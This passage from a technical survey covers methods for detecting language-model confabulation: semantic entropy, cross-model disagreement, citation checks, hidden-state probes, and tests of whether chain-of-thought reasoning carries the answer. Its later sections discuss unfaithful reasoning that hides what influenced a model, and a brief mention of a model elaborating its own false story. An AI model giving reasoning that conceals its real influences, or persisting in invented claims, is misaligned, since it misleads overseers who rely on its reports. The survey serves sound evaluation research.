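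A test that used the same underlying model throughout is more informative. Replacing the original messages with summaries lowered the overall score from 73.1 to 19.9, while removing the ability to write programs lowered it by only 7.3 points. This is stronger evidence for keeping sources alongside summaries than Serval's counting test, because a summary written in advance can omit the side of a conflict that a later question depends on.

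Scroll also scored 94.8% on LongMemEval, another test of conversation memory. On LOCA, which tests agents on long tasks, it scored 86.7% at the largest size. A simpler agent that also wrote programs scored 85.3% with the same model, so most of this score doesn't depend on Scroll's design. Scroll was weak at questions that required collecting facts from many conversations, with a score of 21.9 on BEAM, partly because its searches were too narrow.

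The property manager can search the same way without special software. After searching for "Hartwell" and "rent", she can search for "Hartwell" with words such as "error", "corrected" or "no longer". She should check who wrote each passage she finds, and when. The latest figure isn't always right. If the $1,600 letter only proposed an increase and Hartwell never agreed to it, the rent may still be $1,540.

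## Detecting confabulation by comparing several answers

A model that has learned a fact usually gives the same answer each time it is asked, while a model that is guessing tends to give different ones. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, which detects many guesses but misses errors that the model repeats every time. Finding those errors requires evidence from a second model or, preferably, a source document.

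### Turning ten answers into a score

Suppose the property manager asks a model when her city introduced its rent cap. She gives it no documents and repeats the question in ten separate conversations. Five answers give 1979, three give 1981 and two give 1985. Some are full sentences and others are just a year, so a program that compared the exact words might count ten different answers.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by first grouping answers that have the same meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "1979" and "The city introduced its cap in 1979" therefore belong together, but "1979" and "the late 1970s" don't, because the vaguer answer doesn't entail the exact year. A language model makes these judgements, comparing each new answer with one member of every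 existing group. If nothing matches, the answer starts a new group.

The score is the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the rent cap, the three groups contribute

−0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats.

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy |
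|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its tokens, adjusted for length. The two versions performed about equally well in the original tests.

The formula doesn't include a cut-off, so users have to choose one, ideally by trying the method on questions with known answers. The score applies to the question, not to any one answer, so the year 1979 could be wrong even though it came up most often.

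Sorting by meaning can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The procedure counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

### From the original tests to newer models

The original tests covered six open-weight models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used five sets of 400 questions on subjects such as trivia, biology and school maths. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers from the model at a temperature of 1. They also sampled one at a temperature of 0.1, which they treated as the model's best attempt, and used GPT-4 to judge whether it was right.

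Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a question the model got wrong had a higher score than one it got right about 79% of the time. Entropy calculated from the exact wording had an AUROC of 0.691, and a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true had one of 0.698. These figures treat every wrong answer as something to detect, including the stable errors that semantic entropy isn't meant to find.

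The method still does well on some question sets. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.826 for it on TriviaQA, the best of the four methods compared. All four did much worse on medical questions.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, got far weaker results with GPT-5.4, a more capable model. Across seven datasets, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

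Part of the reason may be that they grouped the answers by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of testing entailment. Two financial summaries that differ in a single figure can have very similar embeddings. In 99% of the hallucinated cases in their set of financial summaries, all the sampled answers ended up in one group.

A related measure used the same similarities without sorting the answers into groups. For GPT-5.4, it scored 0.750 on the financial summaries, compared with 0.492 for standard semantic entropy. The answers evidently differed, and the grouping hid the differences. But the measure scored only 0.538 on questions about finance and law, so better grouping wouldn't solve the whole problem.

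### Ten identical wrong answers

Suppose all ten answers about the rent cap give 1979, but the city introduced it in 1980. The semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten answers were correct. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, asking more times won't reveal the error.

A small sample can also miss variation in a model's answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time has a 59% chance of giving it five times in a row and a 35% chance of giving it ten times in a row.

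Agreement among sampled answers is sometimes very weak evidence that they are right. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which all the sampled answers had the same meaning. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the shared answer was wrong about 44% of the time on a set of Chinese factual questions and 25% on TriviaQA. For the larger ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 23% and 14%.

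Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that models repeated across 15 samples from errors that varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low AUROC on repeated errors was nearly inevitable, because the researchers classed an error as repeated when all the answers had the same meaning, which makes semantic entropy about zero.

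Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many that stayed the same, or slightly more. So as models get larger, comparing answers may miss a growing share of their remaining errors. All nine models are now old, and the comparison covered only trivia and science questions.

Training may be one reason models repeat themselves. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten sampled answers fell into a single group, even with a strict method that grouped answers by shared wording. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered this share only to 38%.

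Liu then compared two versions of Qwen3-14B. For 1.0% of the questions, all the answers from the version with only pretraining had the same meaning, compared with 28.5% for the finished chat version. In another family of models, most of the increase came from preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people or graders prefer.

The rate was only 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B, so the effect isn't universal. A model that always gives the same answer also isn't necessarily worse, because a model that has learned the correct answer should give it consistently.

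TruthfulQA is an especially hard test for semantic entropy because models pick up many misconceptions from their training data. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on it. Wrong answers varied more than right ones on average, with mean scores of 0.115 and 0.060, but the scores overlapped too much for reliable detection. Classifiers that read the model's internal states had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92.

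### Looking for signs of doubt behind identical answers

Several newer methods look for uncertainty that doesn't show in the meaning of the answers. Semantic Energy, by Ma and colleagues, groups the answers by meaning, then scores each group using the logits of its tokens. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before software converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between the scores but discards their overall level, which may be lower when the model has seen little relevant training data.

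When all the answers agreed, using the level of the logits raised the AUROC from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.67, which is better than chance but still poor. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this level isn't a strict measure of confidence, because training doesn't directly fix it. Users of closed models also usually can't get the logits.

Some developers provide token probabilities. Pawar and colleagues combined the average uncertainty of the tokens with the variation in confidence between answers, and scored 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. This helps when a model's answers all mean the same thing but their tokens have low probabilities, though it fails when the tokens of a wrong answer have high probabilities. Among hallucinated cases where all the answers had the same meaning, 21% to 56%, depending on the dataset, looked more certain than the typical correct case.

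The study tested 13 methods, including classifiers trained on labelled examples. For GPT-5.4, the best method on each dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81, but no method was best on every dataset. The best methods' leads were also within the margin of error, and one dataset had only 30 questions.

Other methods are meant to get more information from the samples. *SENECA* (2026) estimates the total probability of meanings that haven't appeared yet. Pawar and colleagues tested a similar correction, based partly on Turing's idea about items that appear only once, but it changed the results for GPT-5.4 by no more than 0.025. When every answer falls into one group, the samples provide little information for the correction.

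Rephrasing the question seems more promising. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, have the model answer several paraphrases, so an answer that depends on particular wording may change. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, who turned more than 60% of wrong answers into right ones by changing the wording, instructions or sampling settings. Paraphrasing can't reveal an error if the model repeats it for every version of the question.

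### Asking a second model

A second model can expose some errors that the first model repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how similar a model's answers are to each other and to those of other models. If the model agrees with itself much more than with the others, it may be confidently wrong. They add this gap to the model's disagreement with itself to get a total score:

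(1 − similarity to itself) + (similarity to itself − similarity to others) = 1 − similarity to others

The model's agreement with itself cancels out, so the total depends only on how far its answers differ from those of the other models.

Comparing answers from several models doesn't have to take more compute than sampling one model. Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The score that combined the five models' answers was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Disagreement between the first model and the others was most useful when the first model's own answers were very consistent, and on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

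*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation, because the second model only reads the first model's answer and doesn't generate its own. If the second model assigns a low probability to the answer's tokens, that suggests an error.

If the second model disagrees, the first may still be right, because the second may be less capable. Models can also share an error, especially a popular misconception that appears in the training data of both. For the rent cap, the manager can use a second model to decide whether the date needs checking, but the city's records are much better evidence of the date.

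### Breaking a long text into claims

Resampling a whole paragraph doesn't work well because the versions can differ even when the model knows every fact. For example, one version of a biography might begin with the person's family and another with their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore check one claim at a time.

A model first splits the text into factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer. For "She was born in Leeds", one might be "Where was she born?" The model that wrote the text then answers each question three times. The program calculates the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averages the results over the six questions. It includes the original claim because the new answers could agree with each other and still contradict the text.

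The researchers tried this on short biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They had checked all 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. Semantic entropy detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

The procedure takes a lot of computation because each claim needs 18 new answers. The biographies had about seven claims each, so checking one short paragraph took around 130 answers, plus the calls to write the questions and compare the meanings.

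Comparing answers could also miss errors carried over from earlier in the biography, because the prompt for each question includes that text. For example, a false profession in the second sentence could make the answers to later questions agree. Leaving out the earlier text would avoid this but might make some questions ambiguous. A tester can instead name the person and include only the details needed to identify them.

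SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a simpler forerunner. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as sampling several more responses and checking each sentence of the original for disagreement or contradiction with them. A later system, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a module that looks for words that are unusual among the resampled responses. This takes little computation, but an error that appears in all the responses won't look unusual.

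All these methods need access to the model that wrote the text. Someone who has only the text and doesn't know where it came from can ask another model the questions, but comparing the two models' answers doesn't test whether the first was guessing.

### Checking a claim against its source

When a text cites a document, checking the text against the document is a more direct test than resampling. The cited passage must entail the claim, but entailment doesn't have to run both ways as it does when grouping answers. A lease can support a claim about the rent even though the claim doesn't entail the rest of the lease.

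A text search can show whether a quotation appears in the document. A person or a model then has to judge whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In many bad citations, the passage is about the right subject but neither entails nor contradicts the claim.

A quotation can therefore be real and still not support the claim. Suppose a model writes that Hartwell's rent is $1,600 and quotes the words "a monthly rent of $1,600". In these invented cases, the words are in the file each time:

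| Where the words appear | Why they don't support the claim |
|---|---|
| In Hartwood's lease | They are about a different tenant |
| "After the renovation, the tenant will pay a monthly rent of $1,600" | The renovation may not have happened |
| "We propose a monthly rent of $1,600" | Hartwell may not have agreed |
| "The tenant denies agreeing to a monthly rent of $1,600" | The sentence reports a dispute |
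| In a summary by the model itself | The summary may be wrong |

A checker given only the quoted words would accept all five. It needs the whole sentence, the surrounding text, and the document's title, date and author.

Long documents make checking harder because the checker must first find the right passage. A language model that reads the whole file to check it can also lose accuracy as the input grows, as Du and colleagues found. It is safer to give the checker one claim and the cited section than to paste in 300 leases with the finished report.

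A check's accuracy on short passages doesn't show how accurate it will be on a long file, so the manager should test it on her own documents. She can take 100 claims she has verified by hand and change a name, figure or condition in 50 of them. If the check catches 45 of the 50 changed claims, its measured detection rate is 90%, but with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. The 50 unchanged claims show how often the check raises false alarms.

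False alarms matter because most claims in a decent report are supported. Suppose a report has 200 claims, 10 of them unsupported. A check that catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag about 9 unsupported claims and about 9 supported ones. The manager would have to read about 18 passages instead of 200, but she shouldn't delete a claim just because the check flagged it.

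### Cost, access and blind spots

The methods differ both in what they require and in what they detect. The requirements below are for checking one short answer or one claim with the settings described above.

| Method | Main cost | Access needed | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | About ten new answers and the comparisons between them | Text from the original model | The same wrong answer every time |
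| Token probabilities | None beyond the answer, or about ten answers for the combined score | Token probabilities | Errors in words the model was confident of |
| Semantic Energy | Several new answers | Logits | Repeated errors with strong logits |
| Second model | About ten answers split between models, or one reading of the original | Other models, and in some versions their token probabilities | Errors the models share |
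| Claim-by-claim semantic entropy | 18 new answers and six questions | Text from the original model | Repeated errors, and errors in the questions' context |
| Citation check | One search and one judgement | The source documents | Falsehoods in the source, and facts the text leaves out |

If a trustworthy source exists, the citation check is usually the best place to start, because it tests the claim instead of the model's consistency. Sampling is more useful when no source is at hand and someone has to decide which of many answers to look up first. A high score is a good reason to check an answer, but an answer with a low score may still be wrong.

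### When the context contains the falsehood

Sampling does little to help the manager detect an error that is in the context. In the earlier case, the model's notes wrongly give Hartwell's rent as $1,450 and the lease is no longer in the context. If she asks ten times, she will probably get $1,450 every time, with a semantic entropy of zero. The token probabilities are likely to be high as well, because the model is only copying a number. A second model with the same notes will probably also answer $1,450, and a citation check against the notes will pass.

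The original tests of semantic entropy don't cover models answering from a supplied document. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that came with some of their questions because models made too few mistakes with them to study. But the models Jeripity Venkata tested almost always repeated a false document when told to answer only from it, so agreement between their answers would not show whether the document was right. Citation checks have the same weakness. In Yang and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave wrong answers that were well supported by its citations.

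Conflicting documents can have the opposite effect. In the invented test with Hartwell's lease followed by the letter, the answers split 7, 1 and 2, giving a semantic entropy of 0.80. The answers vary because the model has two conflicting figures and doesn't handle them consistently, not because it lacks information. A high score on a question about supplied documents is therefore a reason to check them for contradictions as well as gaps.

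To test suspicious agreement among the answers, the manager has to change the evidence she gives the model, not just sample more answers. For instance, she could replace the notes with the lease. If the answer changes, the notes were probably determining it, but she still has to read the signed lease and any later amendment to find out which figure is right.

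## Detecting confabulation from internal states

A model's internal activations often contain signs of an error that don't appear in its wording. Researchers look for these signs with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, which can score an answer without generating it again. Probes detect invented names in long answers far better than semantic entropy does. They are much weaker on errors that resemble ordinary recall, and many fail on material unlike their training data.

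### How a probe is built

For each token, every layer of a model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that later layers use as input. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers.

To build a probe, a researcher collects a few thousand of the model's answers and labels each one right or wrong. The researcher then records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the answer. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

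p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The last step is to test the probe on answers it wasn't trained on.

A detector's accuracy depends on which layer it uses. Zhou and colleagues usually got their best results from middle layers but found no principled way to pick one. If researchers try twenty layers and report whichever does best on the test answers, the score will be too high, so they should choose the layer using a separate set of answers.

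### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about errors, but not that the model uses it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used small open-weight models to check texts from RAGTruth, a benchmark of texts that other models wrote from supplied documents. Probes on the checking models' hidden states had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. When asked for a verdict, the Qwen models scored only 0.661 to 0.728, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418, which is below chance. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples, but the hidden states evidently contained information that the models' verdicts did not fully reflect.

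To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the familiarity signal in Gemma 2 2B.

A probe can also learn to detect obedience instead of truth if the right answer in every training example is also the answer the model was instructed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that such a probe can pass a test on similar examples and fail elsewhere, even though the truth is still recoverable from the activations. In the main model tested, a probe trained on a mixture of contexts recovered the truth perfectly from the final layer. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

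### Using uncertainty to choose tokens

Most tokens in an answer say little about whether it is right. Zhou and colleagues used the model's uncertainty about each token to decide which hidden states to combine. Their main measure, epistemic uncertainty, comes from the K highest logits, written a₁ to a_K:

epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

High logits give low uncertainty. The researchers show the danger of this by asking Qwen2.5-7B who the US president is. The uncertainties below are calculated from the five logits they print for each case.

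| Added context | Answer | Highest logit | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Joe Biden | 30.62 | 0.045 |
| A false claim that "Oliver Trump" won in 2024 | Oliver Trump | 45.28 | 0.033 |
| A suggestion to think about who won | I don't know | 23.25 | 0.051 |

Biden was the right answer when the model was trained. The false claim changed the answer and made the model look more certain.

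To see how common this is, Zhou and colleagues used questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two datasets that come with supporting passages. GPT-4.1 mini wrote misleading context for 2,000 questions from the first and 1,000 from the second. Fanar1-9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question 15 times without context, with correct context and with misleading context.

Correct context made the answers more accurate and the models more confident. With misleading context, the models answered many questions incorrectly nearly every time. On questions that a model mostly got right without context but mostly got wrong with misleading context, its uncertainty generally fell when it should have risen. In an extended version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues found that the uncertainty of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B stayed fairly stable. They take this as a sign of better calibration, although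 a well-calibrated model would have become less certain.

This is partly because the prompt instructed the models to answer only from the supplied sources, so a model that repeated a false passage was complying. Still, its confidence did not indicate that the passage was false.

The researchers then trained probes on 70% of the labelled data to detect wrong answers, and tested them on the other 30%. The table gives AUROCs for the average token probability, a probe on the final token, and a probe on the combined hidden states.

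| Model | Questions | Token probability | Final token | Combined states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.734 |
| Fanar1-9B | TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.739 | 0.765 |
| Fanar1-9B | Maths | 0.757 | 0.790 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.794 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 0.635 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Gemma 3 12B | TruthfulQA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
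| Gemma 3 12B | TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Maths | 0.683 | 0.834 | 0.786 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that combining hidden states works best overall, but both probes average 0.768 across the nine tests, compared with 0.685 for token probability. The combined score is also inflated, because the researchers tried several ways of choosing tokens and reported the best result. Hidden states clearly help, but the evidence for choosing tokens by uncertainty is weak.

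These scores are for answers without added context. The paper reports no probe score for answers given with misleading context, so it doesn't show that the method would catch an error like the wrong rent in the property manager's notes.

### Estimating semantic entropy from one answer

Measuring semantic entropy normally requires sampling about ten answers to each question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids this repeated sampling when checking new answers by training a probe to predict from a hidden state whether semantic entropy is high or low. The training labels come from semantic entropy calculated on repeated answers to a set of questions. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model. It can even predict from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

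Training a probe to predict semantic entropy requires no answer key, because the labels come from how much the model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. However, probes trained on right and wrong answers did better on questions like those in the training set. Like semantic entropy itself, a probe that predicts it also misses errors that the model repeats every time.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

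A long answer can mix real and invented details, so a single score for the whole text isn't very useful. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as a model wrote it, focusing on entities such as names, dates and citations.

Researchers asked models for detailed answers on subjects including biography, science and law. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in their answers and labelled it as supported or not. Entities with too little evidence either way counted as invented. The main training set had about 25,000 responses.

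Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last two digits of the year in "born in 2002". Training therefore rewarded the probe for scoring at least one token high in an invented entity and every token low in a supported one. An entity's final score is the highest score among its tokens.

The best version also added a small set of trainable weights, called adapters, to the model itself. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

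| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Plain probe, AUROC | Probe with adapters, AUROC | Errors caught with adapters at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |

On LongFact, semantic entropy detected only 39% of the invented entities at the same false-alarm rate. Unlike a plain probe, adapters can change the model's text. With a penalty for such changes, Llama 3.1 8B's text hardly changed and the AUROC was still 0.89.

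The labels are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The tests used similar labels, so the scores above are approximate.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without this check, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. The check improved its accuracy on the questions it answered, but a threshold that meaningfully reduced false answers also blocked about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this impractical.

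The method also isn't designed to catch errors in how real things are related. If a model's output lists the rent from Hartwood's lease as Hartwell's, the tenant and the figure both exist, so there is no invented entity to flag.

### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. This casts doubt on the claim, sometimes made about results like these, that models "know" when they are making things up.

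A model asked where an obscure person was born may have nothing to recall and so guess a city. The same model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city. Both answers are wrong, but the second comes from the same kind of recall that produces correct answers.

To separate these errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as associated with the subject if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

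A probe on the final token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63.

Associated errors are most common for familiar subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the people and things with the most Wikipedia page views, or nearly three in ten of its errors about that group. They made up 1% of its answers about the least viewed.

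The result partly follows from the definition, because the researchers selected associated errors for a similarity to correct answers. However, they found further similarities when they altered other parts of the model. An AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance, and on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, Zhou and colleagues' best probe for each model scored 0.73 to 0.79. So some learned errors may be detectable from internal states. But the signal is much weaker when the model makes a mistake about a familiar subject, so "the model knows" describes it poorly.

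### Probes that recognise the dataset

A probe can score well by learning which kinds of task a model tends to get wrong. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found this problem in RAGTruth, which has three tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into prose, compared with 52% when answering questions and 46% when writing summaries.

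The researchers made a crude detector that flagged every response to the structured-data task and nothing else. It had an AUROC of 0.71, while ReDeEP, one of the leading methods, had 0.73 to 0.75. Within the structured-data task, where the crude rule is useless, the version of ReDeEP they tested scored 0.40. An ordinary linear probe they trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on another dataset, SQuAD.

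*Grounding Probes* answers part of this objection. Its probes scored between 0.770 and 0.880 within each of the three RAGTruth tasks, so they must have learned more than the type of task. But those scores come from the benchmark the probes were trained on, so they don't show how the probes would do on different documents.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer more widely, with three small models and seven datasets. Probes trained on one set of general factual questions often worked on another, but they transferred poorly between general facts, biology and maths. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem, though a single probe trained on all seven worked almost as well as a separate probe for each.

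The researchers explain the failures geometrically. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the directions of most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They call this nearly orthogonal, which is an overstatement, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart. Similarity between directions accounted for about a third of the variation in how well the probes transferred.

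The best evidence that probes transfer to new kinds of question comes from Obeso and colleagues. Their probes worked on medical questions they hadn't been trained on, and even on maths problems, where the plain probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.85. Using the same model, Azizian and colleagues found that probes for factual questions didn't transfer to maths. The difference may lie in the training data or the scoring. Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers with a label for every token and used the highest score anywhere in the solution, while Azizian and colleagues used a single token at or near the end.

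Training probes on long answers seems to help. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on long answers did almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones. When tested on long answers, probes trained on short ones had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. A high score on short trivia answers is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on a report.

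### When the conversation changes the signal

What a probe measures can also change within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on yes-or-no questions to distinguish true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B. In some training examples, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should reverse its answers, to keep the probe from simply learning which answer the model would give.

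The researchers then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. On questions about these subjects, the probe began to rate false answers as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero. On basic science questions, the probe remained reliable and the model still got 95% right.

When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's ratings switched back and forth with the role. Lampinen and colleagues think this reflects role-playing more than a change in what the model has learned. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model itself seemed to have made the claims.

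The effect was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version, so reassuring results from very small models may not carry over to larger ones. The researchers tested only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be extreme. Since the change could happen within a few turns, it depends on what a conversation contains, not just its length. The experiment doesn't show how probes perform on documents of 200,000 tokens.

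A probe that works at the start of a session might therefore fail in an episode like Claudius's, where a model keeps adding to its own false story.

### Reading another model's text

Users can't see the hidden states of closed models, but they can have an open-weight model read the finished text and apply a probe to that model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04 compared with a probe on the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* uses a similar method but includes the source document.

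This makes probes more useful, but it weakens the claim that they detect whether the model that wrote the text was aware of making something up. The second model has no access to what happened inside the first, so its probe must be responding to the text and to what the second model has learned about the subject.

### How often an alarm is right

AUROC doesn't show how many alarms will be right because, as with citation checks, that depends on how common false claims are.

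Suppose the property manager checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 (5%) are false. Her detector flags 40 of the false claims (80%) and wrongly flags 95 of the true ones (10%). Only 40 of the 135 flagged claims, or about 30%, are therefore false. The other 10 false claims are among the 865 it didn't flag.

In general, if r is the share of claims that are false, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of true claims it wrongly flags, then

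share of alarms that are right = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

The same detector gives very different results on different texts:

| False claims in the text | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 35% | 81% |
| 50% | 89% |

Many tests contain a much higher share of errors than a good report would. Cheang and colleagues, for example, tested their probes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the datasets used in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), the share of tokens labelled as hallucinated ranged from about 6% in Mistral 7B's answers to 59% in TinyLlama's.

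*Grounding Probes* shows the effect on real data. About 35% of the texts in its test contained hallucinations. For two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their texts, the probe's F1 score was about 0.40 out of 1. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct.

The manager can raise the cut-off to get fewer false alarms. If a higher cut-off caught 25 of the 50 false claims and wrongly flagged 1% of the true ones, about 72% of its alarms would be right, but it would miss the other 25 false claims. She should choose the cut-off using claims from her own files that she has already checked, with about the same share of errors as she expects in practice.

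## Testing whether written reasoning carries the answer

A tester can check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by planting an error in a correct chain of thought, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the answer changes. On easy arithmetic, models usually reach the right answer anyway, often without mentioning the error. On harder tasks, they more often continue from the error. These results don't reliably predict how a model handles its own errors, from which it rarely recovers, and they all come from small or old models.

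### Planting one error

A grade-school problem shows how the test works. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In a correct chain of thought, she uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, has 16 − 7 = 9 left and earns 9 × $2 = $18.

The tester changes the first step to 3 + 4 = 6, deletes everything after it and uses what remains as a prefill for the model to continue. The later steps have to go because they contain the right numbers. The test has three possible outcomes:

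| Outcome | How the model continues | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit correction | "Wait, 3 + 4 is 7, not 6. That leaves 9 eggs." | $18 |
| Silent recovery | "That leaves 9 eggs." | $18 |
| Error propagation | "That leaves 10 eggs." | $20 |

In the silent recovery, Janet uses 6 of her 16 eggs, which would leave 10, so the 9 can't have come from the written steps.

The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023). *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li et al., 2024) reports that models in that study could still reach the right answer after the researchers stopped their chains of thought early or introduced errors into them.

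In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) call a chain of thought load-bearing if it constrains what the model writes next. A load-bearing chain can still be unfaithful, because a model can follow every written step and leave out something that influenced it, such as a hint in the prompt. A model that silently recovers from a wrong step, such as 3 + 4 = 6, may still rely on the correct steps, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the model ignores its written reasoning.

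The planted error must be one that would change the answer if the model followed it. Otherwise, a right answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the error. The tester should also cut some chains of reasoning short without planting an error and let the model continue, because the model may get the answer wrong by chance. If it gets 5 of 100 unaltered chains wrong and 25 of 100 altered ones, the planted errors account for about 20 of those 25 wrong answers.

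### Large errors, noise and repetition

Yee and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2023 or 2024. For each model, they took 300 problems it had solved correctly from each of four sets of maths word problems. They altered a number in the reasoning and had the model finish it. They read the responses themselves because they couldn't build an automatic judge accurate enough for the task.

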